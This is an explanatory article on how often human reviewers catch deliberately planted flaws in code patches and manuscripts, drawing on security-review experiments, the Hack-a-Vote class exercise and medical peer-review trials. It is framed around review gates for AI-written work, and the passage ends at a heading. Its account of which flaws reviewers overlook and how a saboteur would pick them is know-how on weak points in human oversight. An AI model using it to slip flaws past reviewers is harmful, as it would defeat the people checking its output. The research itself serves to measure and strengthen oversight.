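# How reliably human reviewers catch planted flaws in code and documents

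## What a human review gate does and how its catch rate is measured

Human review is a safeguard in which one person examines someone else's work and decides whether it may take effect. Software teams use it for code changes, and offices use it for letters, contracts and payments. Organisations that let AI systems write code or send messages often keep a person at the last step. A commit gate is the point where that person must approve a change before it enters the program or a message before it is sent.

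Most code and documents that reach a human review gate are sound, and most of the flaws in the rest are honest mistakes. An attacker, or a researcher imitating one, can also insert an error on purpose and make it look ordinary. This is called a planted flaw, and the gate's value as a security measure depends on how often the reviewer stops it.

### A patch and an email at the gate

Programmers rarely hand a reviewer a whole program. They send a patch, meaning a proposed change, and the reviewer reads it as a diff, a listing that puts a minus sign before each line the change removes and a plus sign before each line it adds. Suppose an online shop delivers free of charge on orders of 50 euros or more, and a programmer wants to give that number a name so that colleagues can find it later:

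```diff
+ FREE_DELIVERY_FROM = 50
+
  def delivery_fee(total):
-     if total >= 50:
+     if total > FREE_DELIVERY_FROM:
          return 0
      return 5
```

The programmer describes the patch as tidying, which is true, but it also changes the condition for free delivery from "at least 50" euros to "more than 50", so a customer who spends exactly 50 euros now pays for delivery. The diff would be identical whether a tired programmer made the change by mistake or a saboteur made it deliberately.

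Projects differ in who approves a change. In an open-source project, where outsiders may propose changes, a maintainer chooses which patches enter the software. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has many maintainers. According to the kernel documentation's *submitting patches* guide, most subsystem maintainers keep their own copy of the code and want patches prepared against it. At Google, a second engineer must mark nearly every change "looks good to me" before its author may commit it. An owner of that part of the code and someone qualified in the programming language's style must also approve, though one person often fills all three roles.

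An AI assistant drafts an email reply to a customer: "We have approved your refund of 480 euros, and it will reach you within ten days." The order record shows a refund of 48 euros, but the clerk reviewing the email sees only the draft and a send button. A code diff at least narrows the search to a few lines. Nothing in this draft marks the figure as the thing to check, and the clerk can find the error only by opening the order.

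### What reviewers are trying to do

Stopping sabotage is only a small part of what code review is for. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reports a survey of 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft. Of these, 44% said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects, and 39% said it was to improve code, which included readability and consistency but not correctness. Others reviewed mainly to find better solutions, spread knowledge or keep the team aware of changes.

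Bacchelli and Bird then sorted 570 real review comments. Only 78 of them (14%) concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors, and 5 concerned security. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, similarly reports that about 1% of comments concern security. These numbers don't show how often reviewers fail, because nobody knows how many security flaws the reviewed changes contained. Reviewers might have missed hundreds, or there might have been only five to find.

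Accounts of code review differ somewhat in their priorities. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) treats defect detection as the core goal and the other benefits as less urgent to practitioners. Google, describing its own practice, gives more weight to whether other engineers will understand a change over time than to whether the change is correct. It also asks reviewers to defer to the author's approach and to approve a change that improves the code even if it isn't perfect. These rules are sensible among colleagues, but they assume good faith, which a hostile author lacks.

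AI-written code has moved reviewers' attention further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered the relevant question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Thirty-five per cent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These are self-reports from a single company, with a response rate of about 9%, and the survey did not count missed flaws. Still, many of these developers say they now pay less attention to low-level details, which would include a missing equals sign.

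### Counting what the gate catches

In this example, which uses invented figures to show the arithmetic, a reviewer handles 1,000 changes. Someone who knows which changes are flawed checks each of the reviewer's decisions.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed change | 12 (hits) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Sound change | 98 (false alarms) | 882 (correct approvals) | 980 |
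| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are flawed, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The catch rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer detects and stops, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects or questions, here 98 of 980, or 10%.

The rate of mistaken objections depends on which total it is measured against. The same 98 mistaken objections are 10% of the sound changes but 89% of all objections. Sound changes are so much more common than flawed ones that a reviewer with these fairly good rates is still wrong in most of their objections.

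The definition also requires the reviewer to stop the flaw, so a reviewer who spots it but lets it through has detected it without catching it. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* cites findings that developers acknowledge many of the concerns raised in review without fixing them, or merge the change while the discussion is still open. Reviewers also sometimes block a flaw by luck, when they reject the patch over its formatting. Studies differ on whether they count either case as a catch.

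A catch rate measured on a small sample is imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted flaws, a conventional 95% interval for the underlying catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%.

### Ability and suspicion

A catch rate alone is a poor measure of skill, since anyone can reach 100% by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1940s and 1950s for tasks such as reading radar, addresses this by splitting performance into two quantities. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies the theory to people who check posts for rule violations, and the same account applies to code. The reviewer gathers evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items tend to produce more of it than sound ones, but the ranges overlap. The reviewer objects when the evidence passes a personal threshold, called the criterion.

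Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, in units of their spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate (the catch rate) and FA the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the reviewer in the table, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell flawed work from sound work. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval and objects only when quite suspicious.

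Now keep d′ at 1.53 and move only the criterion:

| Reviewer | Criterion c | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trusting | 1.29 | 2% | 30% |
| As in the first table | 0.51 | 10% | 60% |
| Suspicious | −0.24 | 30% | 84% |

All three reviewers are equally good at telling flawed changes from sound ones, but a study that reported only the last column would make the suspicious reviewer look nearly three times as capable as the trusting one. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret if the experiment included no sound items or ignored objections to them.

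Where should the criterion sit? *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard answer, which depends on how common flaws are and on what each kind of outcome costs or gains. In the simplest version, where only errors carry a cost, a reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one:

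β\* = (sound items ÷ flawed items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The first table has 49 sound changes for every flawed one. At that ratio, the reviewer with c = 0.51 behaves as though a missed flaw were about 22 times as bad as a needless objection. Suppose the base rate then falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, and the reviewer adjusts perfectly, with the same ability, effort and view of how bad each error is. The best criterion shifts towards approval, and the catch rate drops to about 4%. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a low-prevalence effect that laboratory researchers have studied at length. A gate that should stop rare sabotage therefore needs a reviewer who gives misses much more weight, or one with much better sensitivity.

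Overseeing AI can also change a reviewer's criterion, meaning how much evidence they require. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), this happens because people tend to merge their judgement of a system's recommendation with their judgement of the case. Their overall accuracy can stay the same while the kind of error they make changes.

The formulas assume that both ranges of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, and *Fairness On The Ground* warns that the estimates go wrong when the evidence falls into separate clumps. Code review may well be such a case, with some flaws obvious and others nearly invisible. A single d′ would then average reviewers' performance on both kinds, although an attacker is interested only in the nearly invisible ones.

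### Why researchers plant flaws

Filling in the table requires knowing which items are flawed, and nobody knows this for natural bugs. Researchers can count the bugs that reviewers found and those that surfaced later, but they can't count bugs that nobody has found yet, so the calculated catch rate is too high. Planting flaws solves this problem for at least one cell of the table, because a researcher who inserts 20 flaws knows that there were 20 to catch.

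The idea of planting faults came to software from radar. Operators of SAGE, an American air-defence system, watched screens for aircraft that almost never appeared, so the system generated artificial ones to keep them alert and score their performance. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg proposed similarly planting faults for programmers to find, mainly to train and motivate them. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM turned this into a method of measurement, known as error seeding or fault seeding. The method assumes that testers catch seeded and natural faults at the same rate. If they find 60 of 100 seeded faults and 30 natural ones, their catch rate is 60%, which implies about 50 natural faults in all, with 20 still hidden.

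That inference assumes that the seeded faults are representative of the real ones, as Cameron (2013) states in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*. Critics of seeding question this assumption. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* argues that defects from a company's own history make a more realistic test than injected ones. This is true for natural bugs, but a historical record holds only the defects that somebody eventually noticed. A study of deliberate sabotage also needs flaws that resemble sabotage, and few project histories contain many of them.

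The lower row of the table is less certain than the upper one because real code contains flaws that nobody planted, so an objection that matches no planted flaw may still be right. For this reason, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on 265 changes with known vulnerabilities, does not count every unmatched finding as a false positive. Matching a reviewer's comment to a planted flaw also takes judgement. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), which also tests AI reviewers, mixes descriptions of sham defects with the real ones to measure how often the judges credit a reviewer with finding something that nobody had planted. Few experiments with human reviewers include this check, though similarly generous scoring could inflate their catch rates.

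### How far a result transfers

Even a well-scored experiment measures one group of reviewers under one set of conditions. Three conditions matter most for applying the result to a working review gate: whether the reviewers were warned beforehand to expect flaws, whether the flaw was an honest mistake or was deliberately chosen to look ordinary, and whether the reviewers were accountable for the outcome.

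A forewarned reviewer knows that flaws, or flaws of a certain kind, may be present. The warning raises the base rate the reviewer expects and so lowers the threshold for objecting. If it names the kind of flaw, the reviewer also knows where to look, which can raise sensitivity. Fault seeding has never had a single rule on forewarning. Cameron has the faults inserted without the testers' knowledge, while Weinberg wanted programmers to know that the program held errors they had not made, because he expected the knowledge to motivate them. Reviewers at an ordinary gate are not warned, so a catch rate from forewarned reviewers is probably best read as an upper bound on theirs.

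Whether a flaw is accidental or deliberate matters because an attacker can choose one that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose ten possible flaws have catch rates between 20% and 95%, with an average of 60%. If honest mistakes fall evenly across the ten, reviewers catch 60% of them. An attacker who can guess which flaw reviewers overlook most will use that one, and the same reviewers will catch it only 20% of the time. An attacker can also choose where to put the flaw. In Bacchelli and Bird's interviews, some reviewers admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in code they did not know, and 82% of surveyed programmers said that people familiar with a file give different feedback on it, typically deeper and more detailed. An experiment that seeds typical mistakes at random measures how well reviewers catch careless errors rather than flaws an attacker has chosen.

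Volunteers in an experiment don't carry the responsibility that reviewers at a working gate do, and this could affect their catch rate. A Linux kernel reviewer who vouches for a patch puts their name to the opinion that it has no serious technical issues left. In May 2026 the kernel developer Krzysztof Kozlowski proposed a patch to the kernel's rules for contributors, stating that only a person with a known identity can vouch for a change as its reviewer. He argued that tools cannot take responsibility for a review. The Linux kernel documentation's change log shows that the patch was added on 25 May. A volunteer in an experiment doesn't have to vouch for anything by name, and may read less closely as a result. The volunteer can also object without consequence, whereas an objection at a working gate delays a colleague who is waiting. Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues on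 this point, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. The lack of real stakes could therefore lower an experimental catch rate by reducing effort, or raise it by making volunteers more willing to object, and a reader can't tell which has happened without a false-alarm rate.

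## Experiments with flaws planted in code

In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) of three well-known types. SQL injection lets text that a visitor types run as part of a database command, and cross-site scripting lets it run as code in someone else's browser. Cross-site request forgery makes a visitor's browser send an unintended request. The developers knew they were looking for security flaws.

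None of the reviewers found all seven flaws. More experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective, which is a problem for any team that relies on its most senior member to approve risky changes.

The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between reviewers probably came from how readily they reported a problem rather than from skill. Differences in effort could produce the same pattern, since someone who spends longer on the code has time to report more of both.

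*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites the experiment as evidence that several reviewers may have to read the same code before one of them finds a vulnerability, which can make manual review expensive and impractical. Many commit gates have only one reviewer, so the results for individual reviewers apply to them.

### A textbook flaw and a less familiar one

In practice, code reviewers usually have no special instruction to look for security problems. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested reviewers under this condition. They told participants only that they were studying ways to improve code review, and did not mention security until the first review was over.

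Improper input validation means that a program uses what someone typed without checking that it is safe and makes sense. The researchers wrote a Java code change for managing employees' holidays and planted one of two forms of this flaw in it. In one version, the program pasted an employee number straight into a database command, which allowed SQL injection. In the other, the program let employees buy extra holiday without checking that the number of days was positive, so an employee who ordered minus five days would receive money.

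Both versions were about 140 lines long, and a reviewer could spot either flaw without opening another file. The flaws also had the same root cause, and both could be fixed with a similar check on the input. They differed in how well known they were. Textbooks use SQL injection as a standard example of an attack, whereas a reviewer looking at the holiday order has to think of the attack without help.

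Of the 146 people whose reviews counted, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The researchers randomly assigned 80 of the 146 to review code with the SQL injection and 66 to review code with the missing quantity check. Fifty-two people (65%) found the SQL injection, about three times the share who found the quantity flaw (14 people, or 21%). The 95% intervals run from about 54% to 75% for the SQL injection and from about 13% to 33% for the quantity flaw, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Braz and colleagues describe developers as seven times more likely to find the SQL injection, which is a ratio of odds.

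Participants who caught the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had met it before. One wrote that "whenever I see an SQL statement, I consider the possibility of injection". Those who caught the quantity flaw more often said that they habitually check what users can enter. A database command reminds an informed reviewer to check for injection, but a line that multiplies a number of days by a price has no similar cue, so the reviewer has to think to ask what would happen if the number were negative.

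A saboteur can choose the less familiar form, so reviewers would probably catch a planted flaw at a rate closer to 21% than to 65%. Even the less familiar flaw was simple, though, and the researchers had not tried to hide it.

To check whether people who missed the vulnerability were simply not trying, the researchers also put an ordinary logic error in the same change, one that affected an unusual case. Of the 146 participants, 76 (52%) found it. Finding the logic error had no statistically significant connection with finding the vulnerability, so the misses can't simply be blamed on a careless half of the sample. A reviewer who is good at catching everyday bugs may therefore still be poor at catching security flaws. A sample of this size could miss a modest connection, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

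Years of professional experience didn't predict success here either, but how often people had reviewed code in the past year did, and so did whether they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Both measures are self-reported, and people who know more about security may simply be more likely to say they think about it. Still, the result agrees with Edmundson and colleagues' finding that seniority is a weak guide for choosing a reviewer.

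### What a warning adds

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the quantity flaw did. In total, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) still missed the flaw after learning that the code contained one.

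The warning may not account for all the extra catches, because these participants also read the code a second time, and the experiment had no comparison group that reread the change without a warning. Nobody who missed the logic error the first time reported it the second time, which suggests that rereading alone did little. But participants were now thinking about security and may have ignored other problems.

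Participants' comments afterwards suggest that the warning worked in two ways. Most of those who found the SQL injection on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to focus on security, so for them the warning probably raised sensitivity. Three said they had noticed the flaw the first time but had not been confident that it was a problem until they were warned. For them, the warning lowered the criterion instead.

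A warning can also mislead reviewers. Eight of the participants who never found the quantity flaw said they had mistaken the logic error for the vulnerability. They knew there was one to find, so they stopped looking once they thought they had found it.

In 2022 Braz and colleagues randomly divided 150 participants into four groups with different instructions, and each participant did only one review. One group of 33 received a plain request to review the code. Another group of 41 heard that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The remaining 76 received the same security request and one of two checklists.

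Everyone reviewed the same 160-line Java change, which registered new users of a web service and contained two vulnerabilities. The program protected passwords with MD5, an old scrambling function that attackers can now defeat. It could also write users' account data into an error log when the database failed. Two security engineers had read the change before the experiment without knowing what was in it, and both found both flaws, so the task was feasible for a specialist.

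The table compares the results of the two experiments. In the 2021 rows, the last column counts everyone who had found the flaw by the end of the second look. In the 2022 rows, it shows the results for the separate group that received the security request without a checklist.

| Year | Planted flaw | Plain review | With a warning or request |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
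| 2021 | Missing quantity check | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| 2022 | Outdated password scrambling | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| 2022 | Account data in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

Of the 33 reviewers in the 2022 study who were not asked to look for security problems, eight (24%) found at least one of the two flaws, and none found both. Of the 117 who were asked, with or without a checklist, 84 (72%) found at least one. The proportion roughly tripled, which is a very large effect for one short instruction. The paper's claim that the request makes detection eight times more likely is also based on a ratio of odds.

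The request in 2022 was also milder than the warning in 2021, because the researchers told reviewers what to the researchers was important without saying that the code contained a vulnerability. An employer could truthfully give the same instruction with every code change, whereas a warning that the change definitely contained a flaw would nearly always be false.

Plain reviewers had often focused on something other than security. One wrote of "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", and added that they would probably have missed the error-log flaw anyway. Three said that finding the password flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment. The only plain reviewer to catch the error-log flaw had in effect been forewarned at work, because their employer, a bank, sends staff warning emails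 about this kind of leak.

Most of the participants who were asked to focus on security but still missed the password flaw said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it. Someone who believes that MD5 is a sound choice can read the line carefully and still approve it. Participants who missed the error-log flaw after the same request more often said they had overlooked it. Those who spent longer on the review were more likely to find that flaw, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. The researchers did not assign review times, though, so a longer review may be a sign of a careful reviewer rather than the reason the flaw was found.

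Neither experiment shows how many false alarms came with the extra catches. Each participant reviewed one change, which was always flawed, so nobody had the chance to reject a sound one. The researchers counted a catch only when a remark identified the planted flaw, so a reviewer who merely said that the code looked unsafe would have received no credit. But a reviewer who made twenty specific complaints had more chances of identifying the flaw than one who made three, and a working team would have to deal with the other nineteen. The link that Edmundson and colleagues found between true and false reports makes this a real concern.

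It's also unclear how long the effect lasts. Participants read the request once, just before their only review. A developer who sees the same sentence above every change for a year may stop paying attention to it, and these experiments didn't test for that.

### Checklists

A checklist should help if reviewers miss flaws because they don't think of them. Braz and colleagues cut a 78-item checklist by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on web security, to the 22 items that suited the programming language and the kind of application. They gave this version to 35 participants and a list of seven items, all relevant to the code change, to another 41. Both lists included items that pointed towards the two planted flaws, and the review page warned participants who tried to finish with items unanswered.

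With the longer list, the short list or only the request to focus on security, 46% of reviewers found the error-log flaw. For the outdated password scrambling, the figures were 57% with the longer list, 68% with the short one and 61% with the request alone. Neither list produced a statistically significant gain over the request.

The seven-item checklist was close to the best case for the method, because the people who wrote it knew which flaws were in the code. A checklist used in practice has to cover flaws nobody has identified yet, and a saboteur may have read it.

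However, the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. For the password flaw, the short list's advantage over the plain security request was about 7 percentage points (95% interval roughly −13 to +28). The experiment could easily have missed a 15-point improvement, which would be well worth having. For the error-log flaw, the three groups' results were almost identical, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a benefit, but the margin of error is about as wide.

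Of the 76 participants who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful, some because an item had made them recheck a line. Others had already noticed the flaw, and a few ignored the list or read it only after finishing their review. Lack of knowledge was again a problem, because a question about whether an algorithm is safe helps only a reviewer who knows the answer or looks it up. One participant with a checklist still judged MD5 to be a good choice, while another searched the web for how strong MD5 is and found the flaw that way. A checklist that makes people consult an outside source may therefore help more than a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

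### Flaws that one team hid and another sought

The planted flaws so far imitate honest mistakes. Braz and colleagues took theirs from published catalogues of common weaknesses and wanted them to be realistic rather than hard to spot. A few exercises have come closer to sabotage by asking people to hide flaws from a reviewer who knows that flaws have been hidden.

Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, used an exercise called Hack-a-Vote to teach computer security. In 2003 his students worked in pairs on a demonstration voting machine that ran about 2,000 lines of Java. Each pair first played corrupt programmers and had two weeks to plant code that could spoil or bias an election without anyone noticing. Some pairs altered the count, while others weakened the login, made it possible to work out who had voted for whom, or let someone disable the machine. Several pairs designed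 their changes to stay inactive during the kind of testing they expected.

Each pair then had a week to audit the machines of two other pairs. The university's honour code forbade them to compare the altered program with the original. Some pairs began with the largest file, and others looked for code that seemed out of place.

Two pairs of students examined each voting machine. Both pairs found the planted code in about two-thirds of cases, and one of the two pairs found it in all but one of the rest. This implies that a single pair caught roughly four in five flaws. The flaw that all four students missed was a start-up option that cut a voting terminal off from the machine controlling the election. In some other cases, the students noticed the suspicious code but misunderstood what it did, including one change that removed a candidate from the final count. Whether that should count as a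 catch depends on the maintainer, because one who rejects code they can't explain would have stopped it, while one who asked the author about it might have received a convincing answer.

Wallach was still running the exercise five years later. He says in *Hack-a-vote* (2008), a Rice University news release, that students "often, but not always" find the hacks, and that inserting subtle changes is very easy.

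The students' catch rate of around 80% is well above the 3% to 65% achieved by reviewers who had not been warned in the experiments by Braz and colleagues. But the students had many advantages, so the comparison doesn't show that deliberate flaws are easier to catch than accidental ones. They knew that their classmates had planted something, and two people searched each machine together for days. They had also worked on the original program, so they could often remember what a passage had looked like. The code was short and well commented, and the rules forbade the attackers to rewrite large parts of it. Forewarned reviewers working alone in the 2021 experiment reached about the same rate, 81%, on the SQL injection. They had much less time, but the flaw was much more familiar.

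The figure also comes from a single class of students who were still learning to attack and audit code. Professionals might be better at both hiding malicious code and finding it. Wallach expected real voting machines to be harder to check because their software is much larger and more complex. The voting machine manufacturer Diebold had a program of more than 50,000 lines. An employee of a company that had reviewed it put the chance that malicious code hidden there would escape detection at 99.9%, but this was a guess with no experiment behind it.

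Ka-Ping Yee and the computer scientist David Wagner set up a narrower search with Pvote, voting software that Yee had designed to be as easy to verify as possible. They deliberately added a bug and, as Wagner explains in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), told reviewers that a particular stretch of 100 lines contained at least one bug. They chose a bug that would not show up in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast sample votes for every candidate and check the totals, so finding it would take careful reading.

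The reviewers received far more help than a diff and a short description. They had a document arguing in detail why Pvote should be secure, and they could question its authors during the review. Yee and Wagner warned them to treat the authors as untrusted adversaries who might lie. To save time, they promised honest answers only about facts the reviewers could verify mechanically or from an independent source, such as how the programming language behaves.

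This is close to the reverse of ordinary review, which assumes good faith. Wagner's account describes the conditions of the search but gives no catch rate, so Pvote can't be included in the numerical comparison. It does show how much information two specialists thought a fair test of hidden code should give the reviewer. They said that a bug existed and named a file and region before asking anyone to find it, while a person at a commit gate starts without any of that information.

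### Stakes, observation and unfamiliar code

The catch rates in these experiments depend heavily on which flaws the researchers chose. Before the main studies, Braz and colleagues ran pilots with nine people in 2021 and thirteen in 2022, partly to see how often participants found the planted flaws. Afterwards they cited middling overall catch rates as evidence that the flaws had been neither too easy nor too hard. Using flaws of moderate difficulty is good practice for comparing instructions, because a flaw that everyone or nobody finds can't reveal a difference. But a figure such as 46% then partly reflects how difficult the researchers thought the flaws should be. The difference in catch rates between reviewers given plain instructions and those asked to look for security problems is therefore better evidence about other review processes than either rate alone.

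Each participant in the two experiments also saw a given flaw in only one program, so a miss doesn't show whether that person would usually miss the flaw or was unlucky. Tools are easier to test repeatedly. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025), researchers submitted vulnerable code to an AI reviewer and, for some examples, resubmitted it with small wording changes that kept its meaning, to see whether the comments stayed consistent. A human reviewer who has learned the answer can't take the same test again, so an equivalent study of people would need many different flaws of similar difficulty. Results from AI reviewers can't replace such a study, because they don't measure how well the person who approves the change finds flaws.

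The volunteers were also a selected group. Of the 472 people who opened the study's welcome page in 2021, 146 supplied usable reviews. In 2022, 150 of 522 did. People who finish a long online task for a five-dollar donation to charity are probably more patient or more interested in code review than those who leave. The researchers also removed participants who showed signs of not taking part seriously, whereas hurried and bored reviewers are not filtered out this way in reviews at work.

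The volunteers had nothing at stake, and Braz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may pay closer attention when they review changes to their own projects. They add that some participants said they never consider vulnerabilities, and higher stakes would not necessarily help someone who doesn't think of security as part of the job. The researchers counted a remark that identified the flaw as a catch, but did not ask whether the reviewer would have refused to approve the change.

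Hiding the interest in security kept participants from guessing which kind of flaw mattered, but they still knew that researchers would examine their reviews. In the 2022 instructions, researchers asked them to take the task as seriously as possible. Participants may therefore have read more closely than they would at work with several changes waiting, in which case the plain-review figures are too high for everyday work. The students in Hack-a-Vote had a further reason to keep searching, since finding planted code was the assignment.

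Finally, Braz and colleagues wrote new code for their experiments so that no participant would have the advantage of knowing the project. A maintainer who has worked on a file for years has that advantage, and may notice that a change serves no clear need or breaks a rule the code has always followed. Wallach's students had a similar advantage, which probably helped them.

But the same design also made the task easier, because the 137 to 160 lines shown contained everything a reviewer needed to find the flaw. In a real project, whether a change is safe may depend on code in files that the diff doesn't show. Braz and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold for changes that are large or do several things at once, since these demand more of a reviewer's attention.

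## Experiments with errors planted in documents

Everyone in the code experiments by Braz and colleagues knew that researchers would examine their reviews. Medical journals have also tested people who didn't know their reviews would be examined. A scientific journal sends a manuscript to outside researchers, called peer reviewers, who comment on it and advise the editor to accept it, ask for changes or reject it. An editor can test these reviewers by putting errors into a manuscript and sending it out like any other.

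Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later overview, nobody found more than five.

One group received the manuscript in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the groups that knew. This suggests that people don't read much more closely when they know they are being studied, although the groups may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

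In the same trial, Godlee and colleagues tested whether accountability helps by asking some reviewers to sign their reports. The two groups that signed noticed an average of 1.7 and 1.8 weaknesses, and the unsigned groups noticed about two, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Signing is a mild form of accountability, since the reviewer isn't blamed if a bad paper is published.

In the same year, Baxt and colleagues published *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, which describes a similar test at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They sent a fictitious drug trial report with 10 major and 13 minor errors to 262 reviewers. The 203 who responded missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

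### Noticing errors and rejecting the manuscript

Of Baxt's reviewers, 15 recommended acceptance, 67 wanted revisions and 117 recommended rejection. Those who recommended acceptance had found 17% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions 30%, and those who recommended rejection 39%. Even the harshest group therefore missed most of the major errors.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, sent reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal, three altered papers several months apart, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on academic publishing. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors (29%) in the first paper. In the second, reviewers without training found only 2.13 (24%),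 yet 76% of them recommended rejection.

These two figures are compatible because a manuscript with nine major errors gives the reviewer nine chances to find a reason to reject it. If a reviewer has a 24% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of the nine is about 92%. The high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of how reviewers would treat an otherwise sound document with one planted flaw, which is what a saboteur would probably submit.

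The number of errors reported may also be too low. Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. Other reviewers discovered that the papers were altered versions of published ones, and some of them looked harder for errors as a result.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later examined which errors the reviewers had noticed. They most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

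Reviewers' recommendations can also change when the number of flaws they find does not. In Godlee's trial, reviewers who could not see the authors' names noticed about as many weaknesses as the others, but their odds of recommending rejection were roughly half as high (95% interval 0.3 to 1.0). Hiding the names seems to have raised their threshold for recommending rejection.

A document's conclusion can affect both how many errors reviewers notice and whether they recommend publication. In 2008 and 2009, reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of an invented trial report. The versions had the same methods and the same planted errors, but the main result was positive in one and showed no difference between treatments in the other. Of the 210 reviewers who replied, those who read the positive version noticed an average of 0.41 errors, and 97% recommended publication.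 Those who read the other version noticed an average of 0.85, and 80% recommended publication. Reviewers also gave the identical methods section a higher score when the result was positive. They may therefore be more likely to miss a planted error in a draft whose conclusion they welcome.

### What training changed

Between the first and second papers, Schroter and colleagues gave one randomly chosen group of reviewers a full day of in-person training and sent another group a self-teaching package. Both covered what editors want from a review and how to assess a randomised trial. A third group received no training.

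| Paper reviewed after the training period | No training | Training in person | Self-taught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second paper, major errors found (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper, major errors found (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Second paper, share recommending rejection | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error out of nine, but trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds. By the third paper, roughly six months later, the gap between trained and untrained reviewers had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for reviewers' earlier scores and the number of comparisons.

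The effect on recommendations lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. The training may have taught people to recognise a bad trial, or it may have made them stricter. The experiment could not separate these explanations because all three manuscripts deserved rejection, so there was no sound paper that a stricter reviewer might wrongly reject.

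Attrition probably inflates all the later results. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, while those who continued had found 2.67. Haste does not obviously explain the missed errors. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper with training and 109 without.

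Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, searched for every trial of reviewer training up to April 2022. Its review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, relies on a single trial of 418 reviewers for error detection. Trained reviewers in that trial found 3.25 of nine errors, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These numbers closely match those in Schroter's third paper, so the review is probably not independent confirmation. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty.

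More specific help may work better than a general course. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using an online tool that took them through the items a trial report should contain spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. But the gaps were not planted, and the tool pointed reviewers to the same kind of gap that the study counted. Emailing reviewers a reminder to check such items made little or no difference in the two trials that Cochrane found.

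### Contradictions in plain view

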